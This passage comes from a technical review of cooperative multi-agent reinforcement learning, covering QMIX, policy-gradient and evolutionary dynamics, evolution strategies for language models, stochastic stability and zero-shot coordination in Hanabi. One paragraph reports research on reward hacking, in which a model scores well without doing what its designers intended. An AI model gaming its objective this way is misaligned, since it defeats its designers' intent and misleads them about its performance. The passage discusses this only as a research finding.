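$$Q_{\text{tot}} = f_s(Q_1,\ldots,Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0.$$

A *mixing network* learns the function $f_s$. Its weights can't be negative, and a second network sets them according to the state $s$. In the two-step game, QMIX learned the correct value of 8 and chose the better branch.

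The restriction to rising functions makes it easy to find the best joint action, since each agent picks the action with its own highest number. Eight agents with five actions each compare 40 numbers in total, whereas searching every joint action would mean checking 390,625.

The drawback is that an agent's ranking of its own actions can't depend on what its partner does. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that QMIX may therefore be unable to approximate the true values in some problems. The warehouse is one of them, because lifting is a robot's best action if its partner lifts and its worst if its partner doesn't.

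An imperfect fit can still lead to the right choice. With one light load each, the best-fitting function of this kind ranks lifting first, with a total squared error of about 67, compared with 171 if both robots rank carrying first. But the outcome can change when the robots have more ways to mismatch. Suppose each robot has two light loads and the penalty for a drop is 14 instead of 8, so a lone lift gives the team −12. The table compares the closest fit that ranks lifting first with the closest fit that ranks it last.

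| Outcome | Joint actions | True reward | Lifting ranked first | Lifting ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lift | 1 | 10 | 10 | −7.6 |
| One lifts | 4 | −12 | −4 | −7.6 |
| Both carry | 4 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| **Total squared error** | | | **512** | **387.2** |

The second fit has the smaller error, and no other ranking does better. QMIX would therefore value lifting together at −7.6 and send both robots to the light loads, even if it had perfect data on all nine joint actions. The fit is less accurate on lifting together, the joint action that matters most, because this makes it more accurate on the four in which both robots carry.

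Rashid and colleagues illustrate the problem with a similar game that pays 8 for the best joint action, −12 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The fit they report values the best joint action at −12 and has a squared error of 400. A fit that ranks that action first has a lower error, 288, so their example doesn't quite work. The warehouse table shows that the limitation they describe is still real.

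In practice, QMIX learns from a replay buffer, so it weights joint actions in proportion to how often the agents have tried them, rather than equally. The partner distribution therefore affects QMIX too, through the data it fits. Early on, when the agents act almost at random, the data contain many mismatches and few joint successes.

Toquebiau, Benamar and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed the resulting caution in a task with no penalties. Two simulated robots earned 10 per step for standing together on red markers, 2 for blue and 1 for yellow. They also earned 0.5 if only one stood on blue or yellow, but not if only one stood on red. In 11 runs, QMIX nearly always settled on blue and occasionally on yellow. The robots could see only what was near them, so part of the difficulty may have been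 finding the red markers together. In the researchers' four-agent version of the two-peak game, QMIX found the better peak in 2 of 11 runs.

### Weighting the fit

*Weighted QMIX* keeps the same restricted functions but changes how much each error counts. In its idealized form, the error on the best joint action has a weight of 1, and all others have a smaller weight $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weighted error in the warehouse table falls to 51.2 for the fit that ranks lifting first, compared with about 138 for the best fit that ranks it last, so the method now chooses lifting.

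Rashid and colleagues proved that some positive $\alpha$ always makes the fit pick out the best joint action. The value used in their proof is inversely proportional to the number of joint actions, so it can be very small. For this warehouse game it is about 0.008, although 0.5 would be small enough. Their experiments used values from 0.1 to 0.75, so the evidence that these settings work comes more from testing than from the theorem.

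The ideal weighting also requires knowing which joint action is best. The practical versions train a second, unrestricted network to estimate joint values and use its estimates to choose which errors get full weight. One version gives full weight to any joint action that the restricted network currently undervalues, while the other gives it to joint actions that appear better than the one currently ranked best.

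The main test was a pursuit task in which eight agents hunt prey. Capturing prey takes two agents, and the team receives a penalty of 2 when one agent tries alone. QMIX, MADDPG and a second actor-critic method never learned a policy with a positive reward. Both versions of Weighted QMIX solved the task.

Two other results help explain why, since in both cases extra capacity alone was not enough. QPLEX, a method that can represent any joint values, also failed, so being able to represent the optimum doesn't ensure that an algorithm will learn it. QMIX still failed when the researchers gave it the unrestricted network without the weighting.

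The results on battles from the video game StarCraft II were more mixed. When exploration faded over a million steps instead of 50,000, Weighted QMIX clearly beat the other methods on two of the easier maps. On a harder map, *corridor*, only ordinary QMIX with the longer exploration won any games. Changing the design of Weighted QMIX's second network greatly improved its results there, so at least part of the failure came from the added complexity.

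### How recent algorithms do on the old games

*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2024) tests three widely used policy-gradient methods, MAPPO, HAPPO and HATRPO, on the games from Claus and Boutilier's 1998 paper. MAPPO is PPO with a centralized critic that estimates the value of a state. HAPPO and HATRPO update the agents one after another, in a way designed never to lower the team's return.

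Dividing each episode's return by its 25 rounds gives the reward per round. In the climbing game, MAPPO and HAPPO earned 7 and HATRPO earned 6, out of a possible 11. In the penalty game, all three earned the full 10 when there was no penalty for a mismatch, but only 2 when the penalty was 25 or more. The 7, 6 and 2 are the payoffs of the safer outcomes. A rule against lowering the team's return doesn't help agents reach the 11 in the climbing game, because if one agent leaves (b, b) for it before the other does, the team first gets −30.

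In the penalty game, the modern methods did worse than Matignon and colleagues' simple Q-learners. But those Q-learners had an exploration schedule tuned to the game, and the policy-gradient methods had nothing similar, so the gap is probably due more to tuning than to worse algorithms.

Adding random noise to MAPPO's value estimates was not a substitute for such a schedule, as it left the scores the same as plain MAPPO's in every one of these games. In a box-pushing task with a penalty for pushing alone, plain MAPPO scored 0, while the best joint policy scores 1.6. Zhao and colleagues' method, which ignores evidence that an action did worse than expected, reached the optimum in all of these tasks.

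Later research still treats the problem as open. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that adapt too cautiously to noisy partners and so converge on suboptimal equilibria. The paper reports that learners that give extra weight to high rewards coordinate more reliably than ordinary learners on cooperative benchmarks.

*Certifying cooperation* (2026) reports that agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever one is available, which confirms an earlier finding. This isn't always a mistake, since working alone may earn as much reward. But it makes benchmark scores hard to interpret, because several programs that generate test layouts accept any solvable layout, including those that one agent could clear alone. A team can score well on these without having learned to cooperate. The generator in *Certifying cooperation*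 therefore uses a solver to check how much cooperation each layout requires before including it.

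## How gradient training differs from evolutionary dynamics

Wiegand's populations and the policy-gradient learners in the climbing game both settled on joint outcomes worse than the best one, although selection copies successful candidates and gradient training adjusts one network a little at a time. In the simplest cases, the two processes follow the same equation. Softmax policies, mutation and the copying of whole teams make them differ, and some of these differences change which outcome the agents reach.

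### Where the two coincide

Suppose an agent's payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After each round, it raises the probability of the action it has just taken in proportion to the payoff $r$, and scales its other probabilities down to make room:

$$x_a \leftarrow x_a + \eta\, r\,(1-x_a).$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, a robot that lifts 30 per cent of the time will lift 37 per cent of the time after one lift that earns the full payoff of 1. Taking any other action lowers the probability of lifting. Averaged over everything the agent might do, the expected change is

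$$\eta\, x_a\,(u_a - \bar u),$$

where $u_a$ is the average payoff of action $a$ and $\bar u$ is the agent's average payoff overall. This is the replicator dynamics in its continuous-time form, with the probability of an action in place of its share of a population.

The psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller described learning by rules of this kind in the 1950s. *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) showed that a version of Bush and Mosteller's theory converges to the replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit. The working-paper version gives conditions for this match and discusses cases where they fail. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the correspondence between learning and replicator dynamics population-policy equivalence.

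The equation describes a population only when the population is very large, and a learner only when its steps are very small. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats these as two separate limits.

Some gradient methods also follow the replicator dynamics. An ordinary gradient step measures distance by how far the parameters move, while a *natural* gradient step measures it by how far the action probabilities move. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that, for a softmax policy, natural gradient ascent recovers the replicator equation and ordinary gradient ascent only resembles it.

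### The softmax gradient's extra factor

Take two actions, let $x$ be the probability of the first, and let $\Delta$ be its average payoff minus the other's. The replicator dynamics give

$$\dot x = x(1-x)\,\Delta.$$

The softmax gradient for an action's score is, as before, the action's probability times its advantage over the average. The first action's advantage is $(1-x)\Delta$, so its score rises at a rate of $x(1-x)\Delta$. The other score falls at the same rate, which makes the gap between them grow at $2x(1-x)\Delta$. The probability itself responds to that gap at a rate of $x(1-x)$. Multiplying the two gives

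$$\dot x = 2x^2(1-x)^2\,\Delta.$$

At $x = 0.5$, softmax ascent moves half as fast as the replicator dynamics, a difference that a larger step size would remove. At $x = 0.01$, it moves about a fiftieth as fast. The table shows how long an abandoned action takes to return to a probability of 50 per cent once its payoff is consistently one unit higher than the alternative's.

| Starting probability | Replicator dynamics | Softmax gradient |
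|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |

With three actions, gradient training can even lower the probability of the best one at first, whereas the replicator dynamics would raise it. Suppose the actions give rewards of 10, 6 and 0, and the agent plays them 1, 69 and 30 per cent of the time. The best action has the largest advantage, but its low probability shrinks its update so much that the runner-up's score rises about 21 times as fast.

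When two robots start with the same probability of lifting, the extra factor doesn't change where they end up. Both rules move that probability in the direction of the payoff gap, so the threshold in the two-action warehouse game is still 5/13. But the outcomes can differ when the robots start with different probabilities. If robot 1 starts at 5 per cent, the pair end up lifting together under the replicator dynamics as long as robot 2 starts above about 84 per cent. Under softmax ascent, robot 2 has to start above about 91 per cent, because robot 1 learns so slowly that robot 2 is more likely to stop lifting first.

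The effect can also favour the better outcome. In the 4/3/0 stag hunt, suppose one hunter starts with a 10 per cent chance of hunting stag. For both to settle on stag, the other must start above 99.9 per cent under the replicator dynamics, but only above 97.5 per cent under softmax ascent. In this case the committed stag hunter learns slowly, which gives the other more time to switch to stag.

### Neural Replicator Dynamics

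Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, removed the extra factor with a change to one line of the algorithm. Their method, NeuRD, skips the gradient through the softmax and moves each score in proportion to the action's advantage:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, y(a)\,[Q(a) - J].$$

Here $y(a)$ is the score that the network with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$. With one state and a separate score for each action, this is the replicator dynamics again. NeuRD is also provably equivalent to using a natural gradient at the softmax output and an ordinary gradient in the rest of the network.

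They illustrated the problem using matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's coin. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time the opponent switches, a softmax learner has almost stopped playing tails and is slow to return to it. The researchers measured *regret*, the amount by which a learner falls short of the best single action in hindsight. The softmax learner's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they added an action that always loses, its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The regret of Hedge, an older algorithm equivalent to the discrete replicator dynamics, stayed almost constant.

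They then trained neural networks on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and the bidding game Goofspiel, reversing the rewards at intervals without resetting the policies. Across 40 random starts per game, NeuRD got closer to equilibrium, and got there faster, than softmax training in all three games.

The repair makes updates more variable when agents learn from sampled actions. To estimate the update correctly, the algorithm has to divide by the probability of the action it sampled. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that this division cancels in the softmax gradient but not in NeuRD. In NeuRD, an action with a probability of 1 per cent has its update multiplied by 100 on the rare occasions when the agent tries it, so one unlucky drop of the heavy load could change the policy a lot. Morrill and colleagues'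 own method interpolates between the two updates.

Hennes and colleagues tested only competitive games, so their results are weak evidence of how NeuRD would affect a team. In the warehouse, NeuRD would help a robot return to the heavy load once its partner had become reliable, but it would also make both robots abandon the load sooner. If both start by lifting 30 per cent of the time, softmax ascent takes about eleven times as long as the replicator dynamics to bring that rate below 1 per cent. HATRPO, which approximates a natural gradient, still earned only 6 out of 11 in the climbing game.

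### Many strategies or one

In a one-round game, a partner drawn at random from a population of 30 lifters and 70 carriers is equivalent to one network that lifts 30 per cent of the time. But if the robots work together for several rounds, the difference matters a great deal.

Suppose a robot works with one partner for ten rounds. If the partner is the random network, the robot's best choice is to carry every time, for an average total of 10. If the partner comes from the population, the robot can lift in the first round, see what the partner does, and copy that for the remaining nine, for an average total of 51. The robot loses something on average by lifting in the first round, but it learns which kind of partner it has.

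A population can also learn by gradient training. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies a population in which every member learns by gradient ascent on its payoff against the rest. In evolutionary models, strategies usually spread by imitation or reproduction, so a rare but successful strategy can replace a very different one, whereas a gradient learner makes only local changes to its current strategy.

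Training can also preserve old policies deliberately. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write policies and the environments that test them. The method keeps every policy and computes a mixture that maximizes the worst result over all the environments so far. When that mixture contained more than one policy, it scored higher on average than the latest policy alone. The evidence comes from one main run and a second seed. Because the policies and environments compete, the evidence supports keeping old policies as a defence against forgetting more than as a way for teams to find better conventions.

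### Mutations and random actions

A mutation changes how a candidate behaves for its whole lifetime, while exploration in reinforcement learning usually changes one action at a time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) says that evolution evaluates "patterns of life" instead of isolated movements.

This difference matters in long tasks. Suppose moving the heavy load takes ten consecutive lifting steps, and a robot that prefers light loads randomly chooses to lift in one step out of 60. It will complete all ten about once in $6\times10^{17}$ attempts. If a mutation makes the robot prefer lifting, it will take all ten steps in one attempt, although the load still moves only if the partner lifts too.

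A steady mutation rate also keeps abandoned strategies from disappearing. If mutation makes 1 per cent of each new generation lifters, lifting never has to recover from much below 1 per cent. Without such a floor, a softmax policy's probability of lifting can drop to one in a million, and recovery would then take about 500,000 units of time on the scale used in the table. Designers can set a similar floor for a network by making it explore at random a fixed share of the time. In a one-round game, this affects the partner's averages the same way mutation does.

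*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical analysis in which the difficulty of exploring by actions grows with the fourth power of the task's length, while the difficulty of exploring by parameters grows with the square of the number of parameters. Exploring by parameters can therefore be easier when the task is long enough relative to the size of the network, even though parameters far outnumber actions.

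### Copying teams or copying parts

In a common-payoff game, scoring the team as a whole makes a difference only if the algorithm also copies it as a whole, which cooperative co-evolution doesn't do.

Copying pairs intact can work even with a small sample. If each robot lifts 30 per cent of the time, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of 30 pairs lifts together, and copying that pair preserves the best joint policy.

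A gradient method that varies both robots' parameters independently doesn't track which changes worked together, even if it scores each pair with a single number. Robot 1's update therefore averages over all the random changes to robot 2.

When agents have separate rewards, team-level selection also changes the goal from individual payoff to the team's total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators have a combined payoff of −2 and two defectors have −6, so selection between pairs favours cooperation, even though selection between individuals favours defection. In the stag hunt, a pair gets a total of 8 for the stag and 6 for hares. Copying teams according to their total payoff therefore has some of the effect of the prosocial rewards that Peysakhovich and Lerer tested, and it also keeps successful partners together.

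### Averaging over perturbed parameters

*Evolution strategies* (ES) are a family of algorithms that sit between evolution and gradient training. The versions used on neural networks today keep one set of parameters $\theta$. In each round, they create a population of copies with random changes to the parameters, score each copy, and move $\theta$ towards the changes that scored well. The copies are then discarded. With noise of size $\sigma$, the quantity they try to raise is

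$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\left[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\right].$$

A narrow peak scores badly on this measure because most copies land away from it. In Wiegand's two-peak function with $s = 32$ and continuous $x$ and $y$, noise on both coordinates lowers the average to about $100 - 64\sigma^2$ at the better peak and about $75 - 2\sigma^2$ at the lower peak. The lower peak has the higher average once $\sigma$ is above about 0.635. If different agents control $x$ and $y$, this average includes the partner's random changes as well as the agent's own.

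*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect on artificial landscapes with two parameters. It compared evolution strategies (ES) with finite differences, which estimates the slope at one point from tiny changes to the parameters.

- On a path to higher rewards that became steadily narrower, ES with $\sigma = 0.12$ got stuck partway along. It got further with less noise, and finite differences reached the end.
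- On a slope with a series of small peaks, ES with $\sigma = 0.16$ ignored them and reached the best region. With $\sigma = 0.002$ it stopped at the first peak, as finite differences did.
- On a ring-shaped ridge around a hole with zero reward, ES with $\sigma = 0.16$ centred itself in the hole. Its copies landed on the ridge, but the parameters at the centre earned nothing.

So averaging can hide the best solution or help a search find it, depending on whether the narrow peaks are the ones worth reaching.

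The same study trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk, using networks with about 167,000 parameters. It compared ES with a genetic algorithm, which copies and mutates the best candidates, and with TRPO, a policy-gradient method. The researchers took ten networks from each method, all scoring about 6,000, and made 1,000 randomly changed copies of each. They tested every copy 100 times and measured robustness as the median score divided by the original network's score. The ES networks were significantly more robust than the others (p < 0.01).

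*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) disputes the explanation. It argues that ES and finite differences become equivalent as the number of parameters grows, and that ES probably works only when its noise is small enough for it to approximate the ordinary gradient. The humanoid experiment can't settle this because it didn't include finite differences. Its ES networks were more robust than its TRPO networks, but the two methods differ in more than parameter noise.

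### Evolution strategies for language models

Qiu and colleagues have since applied ES to much larger networks, fine-tuning all the parameters of language models with only 30 perturbed copies per round. Each copy always chose its most likely next word, so every difference in score came from the parameters. They compared ES with PPO and with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each response against the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, ES did best on all seven models. For one 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 60.5 per cent with ES and at most 32.5 per cent with the other methods.

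Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found a much smaller gap with a newer model. On Countdown, GRPO reached 74.5 per cent, and ES reached 75.1 per cent after 100 rounds and 78.6 per cent after 300.

Qiu and colleagues also report that ES was less prone to *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. They attribute this to ES optimizing a whole distribution of solutions. That is plausible for exploits that need precise parameters, but an exploit that still works when the parameters change slightly would score well across the distribution.

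Even if ES seeks out robust regions, it can end up on the same broad plateau as GRPO. Hoy and colleagues found that ES moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did, in an almost perpendicular direction, but accuracy didn't drop when they tested models at intermediate points on the line between the two solutions. Most of the extra distance came from random drift in directions that hardly affected the task.

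In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown. The model kept improving even though, for much of the training, all 30 perturbed copies did worse than the model they came from.

ES can improve a model even when every perturbed copy scores worse than the original. Random changes to billions of parameters all have almost the same length, so the curvature of the landscape lowers every copy's score by roughly the same amount. ES removes this shared loss by subtracting the population's average score before updating, which leaves the differences between bad directions and slightly less bad ones. Averaging over 30 copies makes those differences clearer. In experiments with noise small enough for some copies to beat the original, training was slower because small irregularities in the scores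 obscured the useful differences.

Training a model on Sudoku with evolution strategies (ES) made it more sensitive to the random weight changes used in training, which complicates the link between ES and robustness. Before training, changes of that size had little effect on the model's average score. After 500 rounds, they lowered scores by several standard deviations.

Yet the model tolerated a lot of random movement. Dailey and colleagues estimate that each update moved it about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. These updates were about a tenth as long as the changes made to the copies, so both results can hold if the model could tolerate the shorter random moves but not the longer ones.

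Their mathematical model suggests why the pressure towards robustness can be weak. If the landscape curves by the same amount everywhere, noise lowers the average reward by the same amount everywhere, so the direction of the gradient doesn't change. Evolution strategies (ES) favour flatter regions only if curvature varies across the range their noise samples.

Tolerance of parameter noise is also a narrow kind of robustness. After training on four tasks in a row, Hoy and colleagues' ES model had lost 3.7 points on a general-knowledge test, while the GRPO model had gained 0.8. On an instruction-following test, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticizes Qiu and colleagues for not examining such losses thoroughly and for relying mostly on one dataset. ES's larger updates are an obvious possible cause, but *Understanding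 Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cautions that researchers haven't established that the distance a model moves generally predicts forgetting, let alone causes it.

### Which equilibrium survives rare mistakes

The replicator dynamics always lead to the same outcome from a given starting point. If agents occasionally make mistakes, they can leave one equilibrium and end up at another. An outcome is *stochastically stable* if the agents still spend a noticeable share of their time there as mistakes become ever rarer.

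Suppose ten hunters repeatedly play the 4/3/0 stag hunt. Each hunts the stag if more than three-quarters of the group did so in the last round, and hares otherwise, but does the opposite by mistake 5 per cent of the time. If everyone is hunting the stag, three simultaneous mistakes are enough to turn the group to hares, which happens about once in 87 rounds. Turning the group back takes eight simultaneous mistakes, which happen about once in 620 million rounds. The group therefore spends almost all its time hunting hares.

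In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, proved that in games with two players and two actions, the stochastically stable outcome is the risk-dominant equilibrium if all mistakes are equally likely. Garrido-Merchán lists the tendency of noisy independent learners to settle on this equilibrium among the points where correspondences between game theory and reinforcement learning break down.

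But the result depends on which mistakes agents make. In *log-linear learning*, agents are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff. *Path to Stochastic Stability* (2018) describes a procedure in which, each round, one agent chosen at random may change its action while the others repeat theirs. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{U/T}$, where $U$ is the payoff the action would earn against the others' current actions and $T$ sets the amount of noise.

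In a potential game, the only stochastically stable outcomes of log-linear learning are those with the highest potential. In a common-payoff game, the agents therefore spend nearly all their time at the global optimum once $T$ is low enough. In the climbing game, they spend $e^{4/T}$ times as long at (a, a) as at (b, b). If two agents took turns and made uniform mistakes instead, one mistake could take them from either outcome to the other, so making mistakes rarer wouldn't single out the better outcome.

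Log-linear learning uses the same formula as the Boltzmann exploration of Claus and Boutilier's agents, but those agents applied it to averages over all of their partner's past actions. A log-linear learner compares its actions against its partner's current action, which stays fixed while the learner chooses. It also has to know what it would have earned from actions it didn't take.

These conditions are hard to relax. *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (2018) analyses a variant in which several agents can change at once, and proves that it selects the joint action with the highest potential when utilities are separable. Separable usually means that an agent's own action adds the same amount to its utility whatever the others do, which isn't true when agents have to lift a heavy load together.

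Even log-linear learning, the original procedure, selects hares in the 4/3/0 stag hunt with separate rewards, because the game's potential is 3 when both players hunt hares and 1 when both hunt the stag.

### How long the mistakes take

Stochastic stability describes the very long run, which may be far longer than any training run. With 100 hunters instead of ten, and the same 5 per cent rate of mistakes, a group that began by hunting the stag would continue for about 55 billion rounds on average before mistakes switched it to hunting hares. The theory correctly predicts what the group will eventually spend its time hunting, but in practice the starting point decides the outcome.

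Log-linear learning has the same weakness. The table gives figures for two agents in the climbing game, starting at (b, b).

| Noise $T$ | Long-run share of rounds at (a, a) | Average rounds to reach (a, a) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | about 150 |
| 1 | 97% | about 3,300 |
| 0.5 | 99.96% | about 2.8 million |

Less noise makes the optimum more dominant in the long run but harder to reach. In this game, $T = 1$ is a reasonable compromise. For general potential games, *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) bounds the time log-linear learning takes to get within a chosen distance of the best outcome. This guarantee is more useful than one about vanishing noise.

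### Where robustness comes from

Neither evolution nor gradient training inherently favors robustness. In the humanoid experiment, the genetic algorithm's networks were significantly less robust than TRPO's, even when the researchers tested them only with the much smaller mutations they had evolved under. TRPO trained without parameter noise. Gradient training can also include such noise deliberately. For example, *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) perturbs a language-model agent's policy during training to make it robust to small deviations.

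What training averages over matters more than whether the algorithm is gradient-based or evolutionary. Averaging over a partner's actions favours choices that suit many partners, whereas averaging over parameters favours networks that tolerate changes to their weights. Lehman and colleagues suggested that such networks might also cope better with new opponents in co-evolution or self-play, but they didn't test this. But a robot could keep working after any small change to its network and still drop the heavy load whenever its partner was busy elsewhere.

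## Robust to which partners? Tolerant teams and private conventions

A partner can behave unexpectedly in several ways. Suppose two warehouse robots have learned always to pass each other on the left. They may cope well when one of them occasionally makes a random move, and each can also work with any other robot that has the same habit. But a robot from a warehouse where everyone passes on the right will collide with them.

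A policy can therefore be called "robust" because it tolerates its partners' exploration, the other members of its training population, or partners it has never met. Each case involves a different distribution of partners, and training tends to raise the average reward over the distribution it uses but may not raise it over any other. So evidence that agents tolerate each other's random moves is weak evidence that they will tolerate new partners.

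Wiegand and Potter studied robustness directly in 2006. Theory had cast doubt on cooperative co-evolution as an optimizer, but in their experience it worked well for teams of learning agents. They suggested that it finds behaviour that performs well, though perhaps not optimally, and keeps performing well when other team members change. They proposed a general framework for defining robustness, chose one definition for their study, and used an existing theoretical model to work out which kinds of problem attract populations to robust behaviour. A simple experiment in a practical setting supported their hypothesis that co-evolution exploits robustness during its search. They described these results as first steps.

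The team members that change during such a search all come from the training populations. The pull towards robust equilibria is therefore evidence that agents tolerate variation among those partners, but not that they tolerate partners trained elsewhere. For example, two separate runs of co-evolution could easily settle on different conventions, with agents passing each other on the left in one run and on the right in the other.

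### Pairing agents from separate runs

*Cross-play* tests the third kind of tolerance by pairing agents from separate training runs. Take two teams with joint policies $\pi$ and $\sigma$, and let $J$ be the expected return. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score as

$$XP(\pi,\sigma) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_1,\sigma_2) + J(\sigma_1,\pi_2)\right].$$

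Each team supplies the first player once and the second player once. A team's self-play score is $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$. If self-play scores are much higher than cross-play scores, the agents depend on conventions that only their training partners share.

Such gaps can be very large in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Players score up to 25 points by playing cards of five colours in the right order, and three mistakes end the game early. A player can use a turn to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank, and partners can agree on hidden meanings for these hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of "blue" meaning "play the first card from the left".

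In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 Hanabi agents with SAD, a strong self-play method, using four network designs and three random seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but only 2.52 when paired with each other. In one badly matched pair, one agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and the other took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

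These agents came close to a perfect score by relying on their partner to act in one exact way, and they failed with almost any other partner. This is strong evidence against a general rule that agents trained together settle for safe behaviour.

### Ten levers

The failure comes from *symmetry*, which here means that agents can swap labels without changing the game. In Hanabi, for example, they can swap red and blue throughout. A convention that uses red has an equally good version that uses blue, and chance determines which one the agents learn in each training run.

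Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. The team scores 1 if both choose the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if both choose the tenth, and nothing if their choices differ. The players have no way to tell the nine levers apart, so if each picks one of them, they will match only one time in nine. They would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, which is the only one they can both single out.

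Self-play doesn't lead there. The table gives the average payoff of each choice with different partners.

| Partner | A full-value lever | The 0.9 lever |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Own copy, settled on the same full-value lever, with 5% random moves | 0.955 | 0.005 |
| Self-play agents from other runs | 0.11 | 0 |
| Agents that reason about the symmetry | 0 | 0.90 |

Exploration doesn't push the agents towards the 0.9 lever either, because that lever has the lowest average reward of the ten against a random partner. The best choice for tolerating a partner's random moves can therefore differ from the best choice for playing with strangers. Even with a stranger, the 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the stranger has reached the same conclusion, so it isn't safe in the way that hunting hares is.

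*Other-Play*, Hu and colleagues' method, trains an agent with a copy that sees the game under random relabelling. If $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, the method looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\right].$$

In the lever game, relabelling shuffles the nine full-value levers. If an agent always pulls the third one, its partner now pulls the same lever only one time in nine, but both can still recognize the 0.9 lever. Across 30 seeds, self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed with partners they had not trained with. Other-Play agents scored 0.9 in both settings, so they gave up a tenth of the best possible score for robustness.

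Other-Play is provably the best learning rule for two designers to agree on if they can't coordinate on labels, but a learner still has to find the best solution. In the lever game, the 0.9 lever has a higher expected payoff than the others only when the partner pulls it more than about 11 per cent of the time, and a random partner pulls it 10 per cent of the time. A simple gradient learner that started from exactly equal probabilities would therefore move away from the 0.9 lever. The agents in the experiment learned to pull it anyway, perhaps because of their starting probabilities or because they used joint-action learning.

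### What relabelling did in Hanabi

For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the five colours separately for each agent in every game. They also tested a version of SAD with an extra training task, in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or unknown. They trained 12 agents for each method.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
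| SAD with relabelling | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Relabelling lowered the self-play score by 0.04 points without the prediction task and 0.03 with it, both within the margin of error. Teams could tolerate relabelling with almost no loss in score because Hanabi has many ways to score about 24, and some of them don't depend on which colour is which. In the lever game, by contrast, the only option that avoids arbitrary labels gives a lower reward.

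Relabelling removes only conventions that depend on the labels it shuffles. Agents can still agree that every colour hint means "play your fifth card", since that treats all colours alike. One of the worst partners in the experiment used this convention. Simple networks trained with relabelling had almost perfect cross-play, while larger ones developed more varied strategies and did worse with each other.

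The designer also has to know the symmetries in advance. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents discover useful transformations themselves. Applying these to the finished policies improved coordination in every group of agents tested.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two agents, their best Other-Play agent and a leading self-play agent from earlier work. The participants knew Hanabi but weren't experts. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 85 per cent with the self-play agent. On the same decks, the Other-Play agent scored higher 15 times, lower three times and the same twice. The study was small, and the agents may have differed in ways besides relabelling, but the advantage was large.

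The self-play agent scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, more than twice its score with people. So an agent that plays well with unfamiliar partners from the same training program won't necessarily play well with unfamiliar people.

Wolski and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether agents from the same program are a fair substitute for agents programmed by different teams. They wrote 22 variants of Other-Play, changing details such as the network, the learning rate schedule and the starting weights, and trained eight agents with each. After discarding 11 variants with poor self-play scores, they tested the rest in a cooperative game called Yokai. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants, which was not a significant difference.

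This is reassuring about cross-play between seeds, but only for one algorithm in one game. All the agents had trained with Other-Play, so they shared a way of choosing conventions that a human partner may not follow.

### Overcooked and the cost of expecting a copy

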